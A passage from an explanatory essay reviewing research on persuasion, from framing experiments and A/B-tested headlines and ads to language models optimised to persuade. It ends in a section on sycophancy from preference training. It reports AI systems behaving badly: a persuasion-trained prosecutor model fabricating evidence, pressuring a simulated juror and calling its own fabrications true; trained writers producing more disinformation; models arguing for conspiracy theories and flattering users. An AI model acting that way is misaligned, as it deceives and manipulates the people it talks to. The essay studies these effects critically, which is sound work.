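The instructions may have raised the ratings. The researchers told students that they were interested in how people experience the profound, and asked them to think about what each sentence might mean. A polite student might assume that every sentence meant something. Rating a sentence as profound is also different from believing it, and it's hard to say what believing one of these sentences would involve.

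The result fits poorly with a simple version of Nguyen's account, because these sentences are unclear. Sperber's observation that people can find it easier to trust what they don't fully understand may apply here. Clarity may persuade readers when they expect to understand a text, and obscurity when they trust that someone wiser understands it. A search that only measures responses could find either without a theory of which should work.

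### Gains and losses

In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman changed the description of a choice without changing the outcomes. They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of these students, 72% chose the first program. Other students read that 400 people would die under the first program, and only 22% chose it.

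In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people. The effect was about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original but enough to move about a quarter of people from one option to the other. Anton Kühberger's earlier meta-analysis of 136 papers found a small to moderate average effect across many kinds of framing problem.

Some of the effect may come from ambiguity. David Mandel reported in 2014 that it vanished when the problem made clear that the numbers were exact, because many readers took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Other researchers have found that it persists with clearer wording. A more important limit here is that the two programs save the same number of people on average, so a preference for either is reasonable. The framing moved people between options of about equal merit, which is easier than making them prefer a bad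 option to a good one.

In politics, people usually hear more than one frame. In 2004 James Druckman published an experiment in which framing effects shrank greatly, and often disappeared, when people also read the opposite frame or talked with others who had read it. A frame that sways people when they see it alone may therefore have little effect in a real debate.

### The case for vigilance

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and five colleagues argued in 2010 that people have abilities for checking what others tell them, which they called epistemic vigilance. If speakers misled listeners too often, listeners would do better to ignore them, and communication would die out. It hasn't, so listeners must be able to protect themselves. They judge whether a speaker is competent and honest, compare a claim with what they already believe, and weigh the reasons for it.

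This argument shows that listeners must have benefited on average under past conditions. Even so, they could be fooled by a rare, well-designed deception, as reed warblers still are when they feed cuckoos. The experiments on how well people discriminate are stronger evidence for vigilance.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. This is about six times the effect of repeating a headline, though the comparison is rough because the two averages come from different studies. People were better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true, so they erred towards doubt. However, the false stories were ones that fact-checkers had already caught, and nobody had searched for the false stories that readers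 were least able to recognize as false.

People are also better at judging other people's reasoning than their own. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues had participants solve logic problems and explain their answers, then showed them one of their own explanations as if it came from someone else. Of those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected the explanation, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

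This may explain why discussion helps. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle that 9% solved alone and 75% of small groups solved together. One member of a group can demonstrate the puzzle's answer to the others, which nobody can do on political questions. When people who already agree discuss those questions, they often become more extreme.

### When people have a stake, knowledge and time

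A personal stake makes people pay more attention to arguments. In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might require a new exam for graduation. When the exam might start the next year, students were swayed most by the quality of the arguments. When it was ten years away, they relied more on whether the source was an expert. But the researchers had classed arguments as strong because other students responded favourably to them in an earlier test, so the experiment shows that a stake makes people respond to an argument's content, not necessarily to its merit.

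People also still rely on some cues when they have a stake in being right. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition raised truth ratings even when people had an incentive to be accurate, and others in which it did so even when people had the relevant knowledge. A wrong rating had little consequence for participants, so the beliefs may be as idle as those Mercier describes. But a cue that affects judgement even when people are rewarded for accuracy probably has some effect on serious decisions too.

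Knowledge protects people best when it is about the subject of the argument. Neuroscientists were not misled by the irrelevant brain scans, although scientists in other fields have been less resistant. Existing opinions are a less reliable defence. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found that people judged the same brain study to be sound when they liked its conclusion and poor when they didn't. Such readers would resist good arguments for the other side as well as bad ones.

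Extra time seems to help people only if they use it to check what they read. In the studies that Ye and colleagues collected, the effect of repetition tended to be larger when statements were shown for more than five seconds. The effect was smaller when people judged a statement's truth at first reading, but that protection faded after about two days.

Few experiments test people who have a stake in the question, knowledge of it and time to think. The closest evidence, from studies of repeated headlines and of statements that people had already judged, suggests that a single cue moves such people's opinions by perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. On an evenly divided question, about 4% to 8% of people would switch sides. That could decide a close referendum, but it is far short of convincing most people who hear an argument.

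## What testing headlines, advertisements and sentences has found

Psychologists usually decide in advance which cue to test, but a website or a campaign can test many versions of a message and keep whichever does best. People have run such searches on headlines, measuring clicks; on political advertisements, measuring voting intentions; and on single sentences, measuring brain activity. Other researchers have trained programs to steer people's choices in simple games. Of these four outcomes, only voting intentions are close to beliefs.

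### Headlines

The website Upworthy ran thousands of headline tests between 2013 and 2015. Its editors often had to write 25 headlines for a story, then picked the few most promising and showed them to visitors at random. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines and 205 million views.

Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, but in a headline of average length, each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised clicks by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered them by 1.0%. About 1.39% of views led to a click, so one negative word would add about 32 clicks per 100,000 views.

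Upworthy's individual tests were too small to reliably detect the effect of one negative word in a headline. Each headline got about 3,800 views on average, which leaves a chance error of roughly 0.19 percentage points in its click rate. A test would need about two million views of each headline to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Click rates differed much more between whole headlines. In one test, a headline about a woman raped at work whose boss tries to silence her drew clicks on 0.92% of views. Another for the same story, which asked readers to give twelve minutes to support the troops, drew 0.21%. The second headline didn't reveal the subject, so readers' interest in the subject may explain the difference as much as the wording does.

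Headlines chosen to get clicks may differ from those chosen to get shares. On Twitter, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in some settings, but on Upworthy, moral words reduced clicks. Words linked to sadness raised clicks slightly, those linked to fear lowered them, and those linked to anger had no detectable effect, although an exploratory analysis linked outrage to more clicks. Robertson and colleagues point out that sharing is public, so people consider how a post makes them look, whereas clicking is private.

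Clicks also fell as the site aged. A headline published one standard deviation later had about 27% lower odds of a click, while one standard deviation more negative wording raised the odds by only 1.5%. The researchers suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new. That is plausible, but Facebook also changed its ranking in response to such sites, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

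A click shows only that someone wanted to see more, not that they believed the headline.

### Campaign advertisements

Political campaigns measure something closer to belief. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) examined 617 video advertisements that 51 American campaigns tested through a company called Swayable in 2018 and 2020. About half a million people watched either an advertisement or an unrelated public service video, such as one on texting while driving. They then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate or how favourably they saw the candidate. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The data include every test of this kind that Swayable ran, so campaigns could not leave out their failures, but all the advertisements favoured Democrats.

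The average advertisement raised support by 2.3 points in 2018. In 2020 the figure was 1.2 points in races below the presidency and about 0.8 in the presidential race, perhaps because most voters already had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In all three groups, the true effects had a standard deviation of roughly half the average. One advertisement was therefore often 50% more persuasive than another, although the difference was at most about a point.

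Hewitt and colleagues then tested whether popular theories could identify the better advertisements. Research assistants coded each advertisement for features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts. Hardly any feature consistently predicted success across elections. The exception was how "pushy" an advertisement was, which predicted more favourable views of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, though not more votes. Some campaigners had worried that pushiness would put voters off.

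Together, the main features explained up to 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the article's figure of 32%. The 39% comes from the 2020 races below the presidency, where the variation was barely distinguishable from chance. In the presidential race, the features explained none of the variation.

Experienced people don't seem to do much better than the theories. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which political professionals did no better than members of the public at predicting the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, but all the groups overestimated the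 effects. If experts can't tell which messages will persuade, a campaign has to test them, and someone who wanted to stop an unusually persuasive message could not rely on recognizing it by reading it.

### How much a campaign gains by testing

Suppose a campaign tests 100 advertisements whose true effects follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The measurement error also has a standard deviation of 1 point, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the advertisement with the highest measured effect appears 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5, points better than average. Since half of the variance is error, its true effect is only about 1.8 points above average.

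This is the V + N model, with persuasiveness as V and measurement error as N. Because V is not merit, even a test with no measurement error would identify the most persuasive advertisement, whether or not it was accurate.

If the campaign recruited four times as many people, it would halve the error and raise the real gain to 2.2 points. Testing 1,000 advertisements with the original error would raise the gain to 2.3 points, but would require ten times as many people and 900 more advertisements.

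The gain depends mainly on how much the advertisements differ. The table below repeats the calculation for the variation that Hewitt and colleagues found, still assuming 100 advertisements and an error of 1 point.

| Election | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
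| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 | 0.47 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

In the presidential race, a campaign that trusted the raw result would think its winning advertisement was about four times as persuasive as the average one, when it was about a third more persuasive. The same caution applies to *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* from Swayable, a company that sells advertisement tests. *Six Insights* argues from the top 10% of Swayable's clients' advertisements that the best messages can persuade on any topic. Unless Swayable corrected for measurement error, some of those advertisements reached the top 10% by chance.

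Testing advertisements can still win a campaign more votes. Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns that gained one vote for every $200 spent on ordinary advertising. With a budget of $1 million, testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 a campaign would have won without it. With $5 million, testing added 15,197 votes to 25,000, because the campaign could afford more tests and then show the best-performing ad to more people.

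These gains assume that an advertisement that does 50% better in a survey also does 50% better on television, which nobody has properly tested. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that effects in the field are about a hundredth the size of those in the survey, partly because people forget advertisements and watch them less attentively at home. The advertisement that does best in a survey might also be the one whose effect fades fastest.

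### Matching messages to people

Microtargeting means showing people different messages based on what is known about them. It gives the search for persuasive messages more freedom, because a message no longer has to work on everyone. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested advertisements about policies, used a program to predict which one would work best on each kind of person, and compared this targeting with simpler strategies. When all the advertisements promoted the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the simpler strategies.

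However, the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment, in which the program also chose which policy to promote to each person. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting on one attribute worked as well as targeting on several. This counts against the fear that campaigns can combine many facts about each voter to find that person's particular weakness.

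Measurement error may be part of the reason. If the campaign in the earlier example splits its respondents into four groups, the error in each group doubles to 2 points. If the groups actually respond alike, picking a separate winner for each gives a real gain of 1.1 points instead of 1.8. Targeting helps only if people differ enough to make up for this loss.

Matching advertisements to personality has shown a more consistent advantage. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found this advantage in all four of its studies but called the effects "rather small". It counted people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale, which someone can do without changing their mind. It estimated that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000 by this measure. Carrella, Simchon and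 colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, report that personality-matched advertisements kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. Personalizing political messages with language models has shown no clear advantage over a good general message.

### Sentences that drive the brain

For *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues scanned the brains of five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They used the scans and the language model GPT-2 XL to build a program that predicts how strongly a sentence will activate the language network, a set of brain regions that respond to language. They then ran 1.8 million sentences through the program and picked the 250 with the highest predicted activation and the 250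 with the lowest.

In three new people, the high-scoring sentences raised activity 85.7% above the level for ordinary sentences, and the low-scoring ones lowered it by 97.5%. When the researchers scanned four other people with sentences of each kind grouped together, the rise was only 12.9% and the fall only 56.6%. The effects went in the same direction both times, but their size is very uncertain because the groups were so small and the results differed so much.

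The search worked even though the predictions went well beyond the range of the original 1,000 sentences. One sentence that raised activity was "Turin loves me not, nor will", and one that suppressed it was "We were sitting on the couch". The network generally responded more to sentences that people rated as less grammatical and less plausible. The activity probably reflects the effort of understanding odd wording, so a search that maximized it would tend to produce text that readers find harder to believe.

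The researchers also tried letting a program rewrite sentences freely instead of choosing among existing ones. Sentences written to raise activity did so by 57% in two people, but those written to suppress it failed. Many of the sentences had turned into something like lists of words, which the predicting program had not been trained on. This looks like the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The extra freedom made this search less effective because the predictor was not good enough to guide it.

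### Programs that steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, searched for ways to influence what people do. They trained a program to imitate how people play a simple game, then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the imitation. This allowed the adversary far more attempts than any group of volunteers could have sat through. The researchers then had the adversary play against real people.

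In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes received a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it controlled when. Its goal was to get people to choose one particular square, and they did so 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that might be expected with equal rewards. It did this mainly by putting rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so players didn't see most of those rewards.

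The players had seen the target square pay more often, so it made sense for them to prefer it. The adversary misled them by controlling which evidence they saw, as a writer can by presenting only the true facts that favour one side. A reader can look for the missing facts, though, while the players had no other source of information. The players also had only a cent at stake for each reward.

The adversary had steered the imitation to the target square 76.4% of the time, so it lost some of its advantage with real people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm steered the same imitation to the target only 58.1% of the time. Steering people well seems to require a good model of how people specifically make choices.

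In a second game, people had to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones. The adversary reordered the shapes and raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 rounds. In a third game, about trust, people decided how much money to give the adversary, which received three times that amount and chose how much to return. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it was generous at first, then returned less and less, and kept everything in the last round. Another version, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, also succeeded.

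Choices in these games are better evidence of influence than clicks, because people acted on what they had learned. But people's choices can change even if they hear no argument and form no belief that would last after the game.

### Do the best messages have heavy tails?

An exploit that a larger search would find should appear as an extreme result, far above the rest. The 292 presidential campaign advertisements show little sign of one. If one advertisement had been 10 points better than the others, and the others had been equally good, the standard deviation of their effects would have been about 0.6 points. The estimated standard deviation was 0.34, with a likely upper limit of 0.50.

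Click rates look more skewed. Half of Upworthy's headlines had rates below 1.07%, 1% had rates above roughly 6%, and the highest rate was 14.89%. This resembles a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed. Lognormal distributions count as heavy-tailed, but in one with the same average and median, the highest rate would typically be near 20%, so Upworthy's extreme headlines were if anything less extreme. Much of the spread also comes from differences between stories, so it is weak evidence of how far wording alone can raise clicks.

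Samples of messages written by people cannot settle whether persuasiveness has a heavy tail across argument space, the set of all arguments and framings that someone could use. They may be too small to include rare messages. If one advertisement in 1,000 were extraordinarily persuasive, a sample of 617 would include no such advertisement about 54% of the time. A bigger archive would be more likely to include rare messages, but only of the kinds that people already write.

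The other reason is that the tested messages are not a random sample of possible arguments. Campaign staff copy advertisements that worked before and reject ideas that seem strange or embarrassing. Upworthy's editors threw out most of their 25 headlines before any reader saw them. An unusually persuasive message that looked unpromising to its writer would never have been tested, and the fact that experts are poor at predicting what persuades suggests that writers do discard some good candidates. A program that generates text could try those too, but like the one that rewrote sentences for the brain scanner, it might mostly find text whose effect its own predictor misjudges.

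Even a clear outlier would not be enough to identify an exploit, because none of these archives records whether the winning messages were more accurate or better supported than the losing ones. An advertisement that moved voters by 10 points might have done so because it contained true and important information that was new to them.

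## Language models trained to persuade

Several recent experiments measured both how persuasive and how accurate language models' messages were. In the largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics by text with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model had instructions to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues.

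People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is how many points higher their final ratings were than those of a control group that had no such conversation.

### Choosing among a dozen replies

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the person saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. This selection raised the persuasive effect of two open models, which anyone can download and modify, by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. It added only about 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8 for commercial models such as GPT-4.5.

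The researchers suggest that commercial models write more similar replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. This is plausible because the gain from a search depends mainly on how much the candidates differ. The search was also small, with at most 20 candidates per reply, compared with the 60,000 texts that Gao and colleagues tried.

The 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports that training increased the persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, by about half, from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Someone without much money or computing power could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot.

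Tailoring replies to the individual added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. The researchers tried giving the model a person's own reasons for their view, training it on details such as age and political party, and training the reward model on the same details. As with political advertisements, people seem to differ too little in what persuades them for targeting to help much.

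### Claims and accuracy

The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The most effective instruction was to rely on facts and evidence, which scored 2.29 points higher than an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values, or drawing out their experiences as some canvassers do, worked less well than the simple instruction.

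In a comparison of the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasive effect. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions and 75% among commercial models.

The number of claims explains the effect of the instructions better than it explains the effect of the reward model. With the open models, the reward model's choices added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained by using the reward model. An extra claim may have a larger effect when a model makes few of them, but the reward model probably also selected for something other than the number of claims.

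Most of the claims were accurate. A language model with web access rated 81% of them above 50 on a 100-point accuracy scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that most increased the models' persuasiveness also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
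| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o, −10 to −14 for GPT-4.5 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The inaccurate claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, the number of inaccurate claims made no detectable difference to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

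The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Its conversations would contain 22.5 claims, 30.0% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. A person would read about 16 accurate claims instead of 5 and about 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1, and would have to look them up to tell which were accurate.

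### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several groups of people, including 56 expert debaters, on ten British policy questions. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the questions, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

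| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In the same experiment, debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points without coaching and by 4.1 points after it. This slight improvement could be due to chance.

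The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed only when the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed. Its lead was then 0.0 points, give or take 1.7. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The researchers conclude that the number of claims accounts for much of the AI's advantage, and in their data that number predicts persuasive effect very well. But the slowed AI persuaded people no better than the coached debaters did, even though it made more than twice as many claims. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. The debaters must therefore have chosen better claims or persuaded people in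 some other way.

The format also suited the AI. Everyone had to type, nobody could paste in prepared text, and human persuaders could not start a message until the other person had replied. A canvasser who normally works face to face is probably much less persuasive under these rules.

Participants lose nothing by moving a slider, so the researchers also tested whether AI could get people to give away money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The result shows that AI's advantage extends to actions, at least when little money is at stake, though persuading someone to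 give to a children's charity is not an exploit.

### How long the effect lasts

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later. Most of the effect disappears over longer periods. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The donation experiment's effect was undetectable after four and a half months.

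An effect that fades like this would matter most just before a vote or a purchase. It might last longer if people discussed the same issue with a chatbot every week, but neither study tested this.

### A simulated juror

Reinforcement learning is a stronger kind of search that repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever earns a high score. It requires so many conversations that researchers have mostly used simulated audiences. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that reinforcement learning makes even small models considerably more persuasive to simulated audiences.

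Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) examined how training a language model to persuade affects its honesty in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model acted as the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. A larger one acted as the juror and reported its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward depended on how much that probability rose over three exchanges, with no penalty for inventing evidence.

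The smaller of the two main prosecutors faced a stubborn juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 0.10. It raised that probability by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 afterwards. The largest possible increase was 0.90, so after training the juror ended up nearly certain of guilt in almost every case. A juror who convicts almost everyone no longer distinguishes strong evidence from weak, as would be expected if the prosecutor had found an exploit.

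Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutor used false information in nearly every trial with the stubborn juror, and in 73% of trials when it trained with a neutral one. Fabrication also increased in two tasks that were not part of the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

Some of the other tactics seem suited to persuading a language model rather than a person. For example, the trained prosecutor more often used lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". A human juror might find that odd or pushy, but a model that has to report a number may treat it as an instruction.

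In 8,800 simulated trials, logical argument was among the tactics most closely associated with large shifts, along with misrepresenting the evidence and pressuring the juror. According to the researchers, the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training favoured whichever were easiest to discover.

When the researchers asked the prosecutor whether claims it had fabricated were true, later versions labeled more of them true than earlier versions did. Extra training in spotting fabrications made it almost perfectly accurate at that task but hardly changed how it argued. A direct penalty worked better, cutting the number of dishonest or coercive tactics by more than half. But with the penalty, the smaller prosecutor's average gain with the juror grew by only about a quarter, compared with about three-quarters without it.

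The same language model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so any blind spot could affect both results. But an increase from one to six is probably too large for a blind spot to explain.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model simulated 20 readers with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each text. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the writing model on the version that most readers preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

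A further model checked the results for problems. The table shows the percentage of texts with each problem.

| Problem | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
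| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

El and Zou's summary gives relative increases, which look dramatic because the starting rates are so low. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, is a real increase, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. But the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance.

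Dishonesty also did not always rise with success. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by up to 29% while the posts became more popular. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by up to 57%, yet the pitches won just over half of their comparisons with the untrained model's. When El and Zou replaced the readers' biographies with basic facts such as age and income, populism and misrepresentation rose again. Disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

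People preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Training a model with simulated customers can therefore lead it to write pitches that real people like better. Detected misrepresentation can explain little of this gain. If 2.6% of the pitches misrepresented the product, and all of those won instead of the usual half, they would account for only 1.3 of the 6.2 points above an even split.

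### Arguing for false conclusions

The political experiments cannot show whether people ended up with worse opinions, because reasonable people disagree about most of those issues. Other researchers have had AI argue for conclusions that are almost certainly false.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue for or against it. A fact-checking program rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The difference between these effects could be due to chance. However, the most extreme changes of mind favoured the truth, with 16% of people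 moving by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

In an experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories more than Gemini 3 Pro did (23.2 points versus 16.1), even though a smaller share of its claims for them were false (41% versus 89%). The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison only suggests that a higher rate of false claims doesn't make a model more persuasive.

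When told to use only accurate claims, GPT-4o still lowered belief in the theories by 11.0 points when it argued against them. It raised belief by only 4.6 points when asked to argue for them, partly because it failed to do so in 15% of conversations. An instruction to be accurate therefore gives the truth an advantage, but only if whoever runs the model includes it.

True claims can also mislead when a model picks suggestive facts and leaves out the context. In the first experiment, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

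Language models can also persuade people who have money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered them towards a right or a wrong one. Participants chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. People get many answers right without help, so this gap overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth. If participants would have scored 71% alone, Claude moved their choices about 17 points towards its answer in both cases.

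Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 argued against each student's answer to a question they had been unsure about. It persuaded them 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the four experiments, true answers were more persuasive than false ones only when students were already very confident.

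These questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. They had little knowledge to check an argument against, and the rules barred them from looking anything up, so the result applies to questions where people depend entirely on the adviser. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, which also suggests that the number of claims does not fully explain that success.

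### A new kind of exploit, or too much to check?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention three possible reasons why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add some evidence, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last is right, the number of claims is a cue that a search can increase without adding merit. A simple test would be to pad a conversation with true but irrelevant facts and see whether it became more persuasive.

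People were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

This is less surprising given the pace. A conversation with the full-speed AI lasted about 14 minutes and contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds. If checking a claim takes two minutes, checking all 37 would take over an hour. The reader could check a few claims and judge the rest by those, but this works only if the few are typical.

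The results with people look more like this kind of overload than like a supernormal stimulus, because in Costello and colleagues' first experiment the false side was about as persuasive as the true side, not more. Debaters have long known that an opponent cannot answer twenty points in the time it takes to answer three. The tactic is old, but AI can use it faster than any person and on thousands of people at once, which makes it a serious problem.

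The simulated juror is a much clearer case of an exploit, but the exploit worked on a program rather than a person. The strongest searches ran against language models, while the search that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested on people chose among only 12 to 20 replies at a time. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary seemed to need a good imitation of human players, and nobody knows how well the Old Bailey model imitates a human juror. Wei and colleagues could test this fairly cheaply by asking people to read the trained prosecutor's speeches and decide whether to convict.

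## Language models trained to please their users

Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people like, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This leads to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them more than the facts warrant. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic answers as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them, without being any better. Most chatbots aren't instructed to change anyone's mind, and users usually already hold the beliefs that a sycophantic answer supports, so the risk is that they become too sure of them.

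### How approval becomes a training signal

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it to imitate example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a score r, chosen so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

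The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a much stronger tendency in the model. If raters choose an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 55% of the time, the agreeing answer's score is 0.20 higher. Training usually includes a penalty of strength β for straying from the model's original behavior. In the ideal case, training with this penalty multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by exp(0.20/β). If β is 0.1, a model that agreed half the time before training will agree 88% of the time afterward.

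In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list several reasons people approve of answers they shouldn't. People like support for their own views, judge an answer before its consequences appear, and can't see everything the chatbot has done.

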